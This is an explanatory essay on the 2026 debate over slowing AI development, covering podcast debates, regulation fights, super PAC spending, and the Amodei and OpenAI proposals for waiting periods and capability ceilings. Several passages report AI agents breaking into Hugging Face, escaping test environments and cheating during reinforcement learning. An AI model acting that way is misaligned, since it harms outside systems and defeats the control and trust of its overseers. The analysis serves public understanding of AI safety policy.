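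Their failure to answer each other was clearest near the end. By the viewer's account, Leahy asked when it would be right to slow down and how anyone would know, then shouted, "You don't have a plan!" The viewer thought Leahy was assuming that AI would advance too fast for people to stop later. The question was still a good one, because an advocate who would slow down in some circumstances should be able to name them, and a critic who thinks the time has already come should be able to say what evidence would change their mind.

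Both men distrusted existing institutions. Leahy said he didn't trust them with very powerful technology, so he wanted to slow AI development, while Verdon wanted to speed it up because he didn't trust them to restrict technology. This is a problem for both positions, because Leahy would need governments to enforce a slowdown and Verdon relies on competition that needs courts to protect it.

During the debate, Leahy used a thought experiment about shooting an opponent to explain why society has to limit competition. Verdon objected mildly at the time but later accused him online of calling for violence. Mowshowitz considers the example a mistake but does not see it as a threat, since Leahy's point was that laws against violence make debates possible.

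### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Dwarkesh Patel hosted a less hostile debate on 27 November 2026. His guests were Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the two agreed on much more than he had expected.

Patel opened by saying that Kokotajlo thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs unless companies slow down substantially. Losing control needn't mean that everyone dies, and a forecast of what happens without a slowdown is partly an argument for slowing down.

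Erdil mainly argued that there isn't enough evidence to expect a "software-only singularity", in which AIs improve AI research without needing much more computing power or real-world data. Each improvement would make the next one easier, until the loop produced perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. Kokotajlo thought there was over a 50% chance that AIs would be more competent than any human expert before 2029.

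Even in this friendly exchange, Kokotajlo's first reply only partly addressed Erdil's objection. Erdil doubted that the loop would run for long with a fixed supply of computing power. Kokotajlo mostly forecast when AI would fully automate AI research, which he thought was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expected progress to speed up a lot after that, but conceded that this was uncertain.

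Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree about when AI will automate its own research and still disagree about superintelligence. Both might put the chance of automation before 2029 at 80%. If the loop then has a 65% chance of running far enough to produce superintelligence, the combined probability is 52%, close to Kokotajlo's estimate, while a 25% chance gives 20%, which is Erdil's.

Patel identifies another important disagreement, over how well future AIs would treat people and how much it matters that today's seem fairly nice. This may affect estimates of the danger more than the difference in forecasts does. If both men thought there was a 60% chance that superintelligent AIs would treat people terribly, their forecasts of 20% and 50% would imply risks of 12% and 30%, both alarming. If Erdil thought the chance was 5%, his 20% forecast would imply a risk of 1%.

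They agreed that the world needs a sensible plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if safe superintelligence will require a treaty. Erdil still thinks it is too early to pause. The episode's subtitle gives a reason for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years could justify a pause by itself, so his reluctance must also depend on how he expects the AIs to behave or when he thinks a pause would do the most good.

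Patel mentions no quarrel over whether humanity should survive. Kokotajlo and Erdil both gave probabilities for an event with a date, which made their disagreement much easier to pinpoint than Leahy and Verdon's. They also made checkable predictions. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AIs will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed, but his median date for full automation is 2040. That is sooner than the title of his 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, suggests.

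### Accusations of motive

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and "bootleggers", who would profit from rules that keep competitors out. The names come from alcohol prohibition in the United States. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar accusation in October 2025, writing that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

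There is some evidence that AI companies support regulation to protect themselves from smaller rivals. In 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI, and established companies can usually meet licensing requirements more easily than new ones. But companies that mainly wanted this protection would not support rules that apply only to large companies. Anthropic endorsed a California law that places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which spares most start-ups.

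Some also suspect that the warnings are advertising, since saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. The best evidence against this comes from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces his posts, which accuse both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, and said that executives and senior researchers often soften their language in public but express fear in private. If the warnings were advertising, one would expect them to sound more alarmed in public than in private.

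Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a press release because the person gives something up. But it shows only that Coxon is afraid, and he could be wrong.

Some AI ethicists suspect that talk of extinction is meant to distract the public from harms happening now. Häggström describes two preliminary studies that provide evidence against such a distracting effect, though neither shows what anyone intended. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety were more willing to support work on AI ethics.

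Critics can point to advocates' financial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which stand to gain if governments leave them alone. Mechanize's customers are AI labs, and Patel disclosed in 2025 that he had invested in the company. But a financial interest doesn't show whether the money or the belief came first, since people often invest in a technology because they already believe in it, just as people who fear AI take jobs in safety.

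Safety-focused critics also attack each other. In Shapira's *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers*, the activist Holly Elmore calls Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" for joining Anthropic and describes Mowshowitz's work as "the definition of regulatory capture". Mowshowitz isn't a regulator, so she seems to mean that he has grown too close to the industry he scrutinizes. Elmore also says nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. Hubinger's blunt public statement is evidence against that, though it doesn't show that staying there makes AI safer.

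Motives matter most when people have to take someone's word for something, such as the results of a company's private tests, and much less when the argument is public. Andreessen's case for growth would be just as good or bad if he had never invested in anything, and anyone can check whether Leahy's conclusion follows from his premises.

### Torres on what the two sides share

Torres believes that the two sides agree more than they appear to. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and regards them together as the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. In Torres's view, many people who hold this worldview want posthuman successors and disagree only about whether these should be separate AIs or transformed humans.

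The two sides have common roots. The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* traces today's fears about AI to the Extropians, a group of extreme techno-optimists that began in the 1980s. Torres also gives more recent examples. Altman thinks people will have to merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains so someone can digitise them later. Amodei has written that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", though he also sees risks.

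People who share a history can want different things. Häggström calls much of Torres's work with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru "grievance archaeology". Häggström used to defend AI safety partly by appealing to people who might live millions of years from now. He now prefers to stress that AI might kill everyone alive. That reason for caution would appeal equally to someone who finds digital minds repulsive.

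Häggström would rather see safety-focused critics and AI ethicists work together against accelerationists, since both want companies to take risks seriously. In a public debate in June 2023, however, LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued together that AI poses no existential risk. Which two groups seem closest depends on whether one compares them by the kind of future they want, as Torres does, or by how careful they are about getting there, as Häggström does. Häggström concedes that the heads of the leading labs have warned about extinction and raced ahead anyway.

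People who want voluntary transformation can also reply that this differs from accepting replacement, just as someone who wants villagers to be free to move to the city doesn't necessarily want the village to disappear. If a few people enhanced themselves and everyone else stayed as they were, nobody would lose anything they wanted to keep. Torres answers that powerful posthumans wouldn't tolerate unenhanced people for long.

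That is a reason to demand protection for people who decline, and advocates of transformation who ignore the problem deserve criticism. But voluntary transformation and replacement are still different aims. Someone who insists on consent has to oppose a transformation that would push the remaining humans out, while someone who accepts replacement may not mind. The difference also matters for alignment, because voluntary transformation requires an AI that respects a refusal.

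### Newport's rejection of superintelligence

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects an assumption that many people on both sides share. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, his response to the warnings from Anthropic's staff in September 2026, he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He says the idea that AI will solve the remaining problems by improving itself is an old one that lets people avoid technical details.

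Newport nevertheless wants somebody to intervene. People who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way, and Newport thinks this explains the attack on Hugging Face. Newport compares OpenAI's experiment to sending a fleet of experimental cars onto a motorway and hoping that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. Newport would restrain the companies chasing superintelligence and let other AI research continue.

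This explanation of the incident is plausible but incomplete. One reader pointed out that models from other companies also escaped their test environments, so the beliefs of people at OpenAI and Anthropic can't be the whole cause. The same reader objected that in early 2026 leading models scored at most 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of reasoning without language, and by September they had completely solved it. Another reader replied that benchmarks measure knowledge more than intelligence. Solving one test doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, but such rapid progress casts serious doubt on a prediction that many key innovations are still missing.

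In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees with sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, and he thinks it is wrong to expect GPT-6 to automate all office work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI will help build better AI. Newport is right that this idea dates from the 1960s, but its age is little evidence of whether it will work now that AI can do some of the research.

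Another of Newport's readers argued that superintelligence is impossible in principle because a machine working from fixed axioms would sometimes need human help. The argument relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But people also make mistakes, and nobody has shown that they can recognise every truth a machine would miss. A superintelligence would only have to be much better than people, not perfect, just as chess programs beat every human player without having solved chess.

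## Campaign money, government policy and the 2026 calls to slow down

Bills, speeches and campaign donations affect how fast companies build AI. Advocates of rapid development had some notable successes in US politics in 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies said the industry should slow down.

### Fights over state laws

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Andreessen's firm a16z, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Musk supported it, even though his company xAI was building a frontier model. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, Amodei told the governor, Gavin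 Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He had a point, since the cost of training a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. But the cost threshold also exempted most start-ups, which many of the bill's opponents said they wanted to protect.

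The Trump administration was more hostile to AI regulation in general. In his Paris speech of February 2025, Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also advised governments to ask who benefits when a big established company requests safety rules. Sacks later directed much the same suspicion at Anthropic.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

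The best argument for overriding state laws is that companies sell the same model everywhere, so one large state can in effect make rules for the whole country. That is a good reason to have a national law, but the 2025 ban would have blocked state laws without replacing them. Amodei publicly opposed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his more recent view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also thinks a company that obeys the law should still be liable if its carelessness hurts somebody. Mowshowitz agrees with him about frontier AI, but would let Congress override the states on more ordinary issues such as deepfakes and the labelling of AI content.

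### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a kind of US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its early donors included a16z, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. The group wants one national set of AI rules and campaigns against politicians who favour strict state laws. A rival network, Public First, backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave that network $20 million in February 2026.

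Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written a state AI safety bill, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked the campaign spending for The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the results. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, in which parties choose their candidates, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. He lost in June and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

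After that, the group became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, while its network held $34 million in cash. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny also reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog says this breaks disclosure rules.

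Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow" to efforts against regulation. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts $250 million in combined spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs. They won the safe races, but most of their money in competitive races went to losers. A high win rate can therefore mean very little. A group that backs 40 safe candidates and 10 in close races, and loses eight of the close ones, can still advertise an 84% win rate.

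The results are weak evidence of what voters think about extinction, though. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes much of the backlash to anger about data centres. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. In the race where the AI networks spent the most, the candidate that Leading the Future opposed lost.

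### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became public in early September, in posts that about 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who publicly supported Coxon, leads the company's alignment science, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had advanced much faster since the summer by helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He didn't give the resignation as a reason. Amodei thinks a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and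 cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei also said he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because models at that time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models do show the relevant faults, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to hurry at first and pause late, except that Amodei wants to slow down before a system capable of superintelligence exists.

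Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

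Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei models it on banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest banks. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because supervisors worked inside big American banks before the 2008 crisis and didn't prevent it.

Musk replied within hours, "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

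Karpf was less impressed, and asked whether anyone should let the industry police itself. He doubted that Amodei, even if sincere, was the right person to set the pace, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. This is a strong objection to relying on companies' promises, but a weaker one to the plan as a whole, since two of Amodei's three steps involve governments.

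### Replies from the government and from advocates

Trump rejected the calls to slow down almost at once. Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right* that Trump first said a slowdown would give China an advantage. On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

The most serious worry is that if only American companies slow down, a Chinese company might reach superintelligence first and might be no more careful. Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can hold China back by restricting exports of advanced chips. Whether he is right depends on the size of the lead. A country can spend six months on safety and stay in front if it is nine months ahead, but not if it is only three months ahead.

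The administration's actions didn't entirely match Trump's words. About two weeks later, the heads of the AI companies signed a White House accord on what the president calls "super intelligence". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) notes that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But it is only "morally binding", so no court will enforce it. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) writes that the government has wavered between something close to licensing the most capable models and urging companies to go even faster.

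Sacks replied differently, saying that the companies are free to slow down without first demanding rules. This isn't an argument against slowing down, since someone can oppose AI regulation without objecting if Anthropic chooses to pause for a year.

Sacks is right that no law makes a company train its next model. But a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still not want to do it alone. Suppose its first choice is that all the companies slow down, its second is that they all race, and its last is that it slows down while the others race. Such a company will keep racing and also ask for rules that bind its rivals, and it can do both without hypocrisy. The companies can't easily solve the problem among themselves, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei says this is why some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need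 government support.

The same reasoning can become an excuse, since any company can say that it would slow down if the others did. Sacks's reply is a good test of whether a company means this, because one that does should be willing to make at least some sacrifice on its own.

A post linked to the War Department, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, responded by rejecting effective altruism, but it didn't address either of Amodei's reasons for slowing down. Anthropic has many ties to that movement, so an official who distrusts it may also distrust Amodei's motives. Still, a person can accept both reasons without having any opinion on effective altruism.

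Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. To someone who fears a dominant Anthropic, as Verdon does, a slowdown agreed among today's leading AI companies looks like a way to keep them ahead. Andreessen's clearest response to calls for regulation is his firm's funding of Leading the Future.

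### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, and Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Both companies had already slowed some of their work. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after one of its agents escaped from a test environment. Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

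The two essays would limit different things. The table compares them:

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What they would limit | How quickly AI can improve its successors, and the pace of the frontier | How capable superintelligence becomes relative to people |
| How they would measure it | Days since a new model finished training | Perplexity, a score for predicting text |
| What must happen before a company goes on | The waiting period ends; a law would also require risk assessments, tests and audits | The company shows that its safeguards are good enough for the next threshold |
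| Who would check | Evaluators inside the companies, government agencies and other outside testers | The essay names nobody |
| Who would make the rules | Congress | The companies, by agreement, with society deciding how far AI should go |

Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, writes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it should get.

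Amodei wants the law to forbid companies from using a new frontier model to improve later ones until a set period has passed, and he recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap as a sign of the commercial pressure on the company. Amodei calls the shorter period an experiment and says it may grow. He argues that even 14 days prevents a new model from starting work on its successor at once and gives researchers some time to study the model first.

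How much a wait slows things down depends on how long each generation would take without it. If nobody can work on the next model until the wait is over, a wait of W days and a research time of T days allow 365/(W + T) generations a year:

| Research time per generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
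| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

At roughly the present pace, a 14-day wait makes little difference. Even the small effect in the top row is an overestimate, because people and older models can continue the research during the wait. The wait matters much more if AI starts to produce new generations in days. However clever the models became, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 60-day wait at most six.

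Under a waiting period, a company could still make each generation a bigger step, and AI could still eventually go far beyond human ability. The waiting period also relies on the company to say when a model "advances the frontier". Someone at Anthropic who wanted to avoid the wait could describe a new model as a minor update, which is one reason to have outside evaluators inside the company.

Anthropic has good reason to worry about AI speeding up its own development. The evaluation group METR found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast because of AI's help. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin. Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial", and the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in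 early trading on the day the essay appeared, which is weak evidence that investors didn't mind.

Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's precautions. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but doubts that the overall trade-off is worthwhile. By staying in the lead, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and Mowshowitz thinks even the best available safety practices are far from good enough. Amodei grants that a company can also set an example without being in the lead, though with somewhat less force.

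### A ceiling on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman write that even perfectly aligned AI might be so far beyond human understanding that people couldn't control it. A waiting period would not address this worry. They therefore want companies to agree on "evolving limits" to how smart AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and they want every leading company to make the same commitment.

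The heads of one of the companies most likely to build superintelligence now say that humans should remain able to control it, even if it would behave well without that control. Their position is far from Sutton's view that people should welcome succession by AI.

Newton had already heard several speakers propose a ceiling in October at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley. He pointed out that a strict version would amount to a ban on superhuman AI, which nobody yet has the means to enforce.

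The OpenAI essay leaves that problem open. As Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen to one that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education writer Stephen Downes calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that rises only when safety improves is still a limit, but it is a fair description of the essay, which gives no number that a company could exceed.

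OpenAI has at least suggested what the number could measure. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity and published OpenAI's own scores. To work it out, someone gives a model a text that it hasn't seen and records the probability p that it gave to each token before that token appeared. Over N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

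The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private test, and that models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 between those two points. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Small differences in the score can therefore go with very large differences in ability. Under Pachocki's plan, companies wouldn't cross the first limit until their ability to monitor AI had reached a definite milestone.

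One advantage of the proposal is that the score comes from the first stage of training, before a company has taught the model to do well on particular tests. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the score is also a better guide than computing power, because much of the recent progress has come from using the same computing power more efficiently. A threshold based on perplexity would capture that progress, unlike one based on cost, such as the threshold in SB 1047.

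### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but thinks loss alone would make a bad limit.

His main objection is that loss measures only the first stage of training. Much of a model's ability now comes from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as coding and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Ranking models by loss can even put them in the wrong order. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on the index against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

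Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to cheat. A company could get around the limit, giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that a model's loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong.

The objection that matters most for safety is that a badly chosen limit could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". They would put more effort into it if they could no longer improve the first stage of training. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. The elaborate cheating by OpenAI's agents also grew during a reinforcement learning run.

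Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.80 at OpenAI and one of 0.80 at Anthropic aren't comparable. Outside evaluators could solve this by testing every company's models on one secret collection of text. They would have more trouble relating perplexity to human ability. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By this measure AI passed human level years ago, so the score can't show how far ahead of people a superintelligence is, which is the gap Altman and Brockman want to limit.

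Kaplan would track loss along with three other measures: how capable a model is after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This is a better list, because two of the three measure dangers directly. It is also harder to turn into a rule, because companies would have to agree on a threshold for each item, and each has a reason to prefer the measure on which its own models look furthest from the limit. Pachocki still wants a firm line, and told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 7 December, "We must establish a stopping point."

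### Brockman's donations and Brockman's essay

One of the two people who signed OpenAI's call for limits had helped fund Leading the Future, the largest campaign against politicians who want to regulate AI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis, an OpenAI executive or OpenAI's investors provided a large part of the campaign's money.

The two positions are compatible, since a person can believe both that superintelligence needs limits and that state legislators are the wrong people to set them. Leading the Future opposes strict state laws and says it wants national rules. The November essay calls for companies to agree on limits, without assigning enforcement to any government.

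Altman and Brockman say they want shared rules because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. But a company that keeps a voluntary agreement would also fall behind if its rivals quietly broke it. Their argument therefore supports binding law, which makes it odd that Brockman's money was used against Bores, who had already written one AI safety law and wanted to go to Congress.

Brockman may have changed his mind. He began funding Leading the Future almost a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Altman told the New York Times on 18 November that he and Brockman agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", but differ about the risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). The essay they published twelve days later may reflect only what they could agree on. Brockman's next donations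 should be more informative, particularly if Congress takes up a law like the one Amodei proposes and Leading the Future has to decide whether to fight it.
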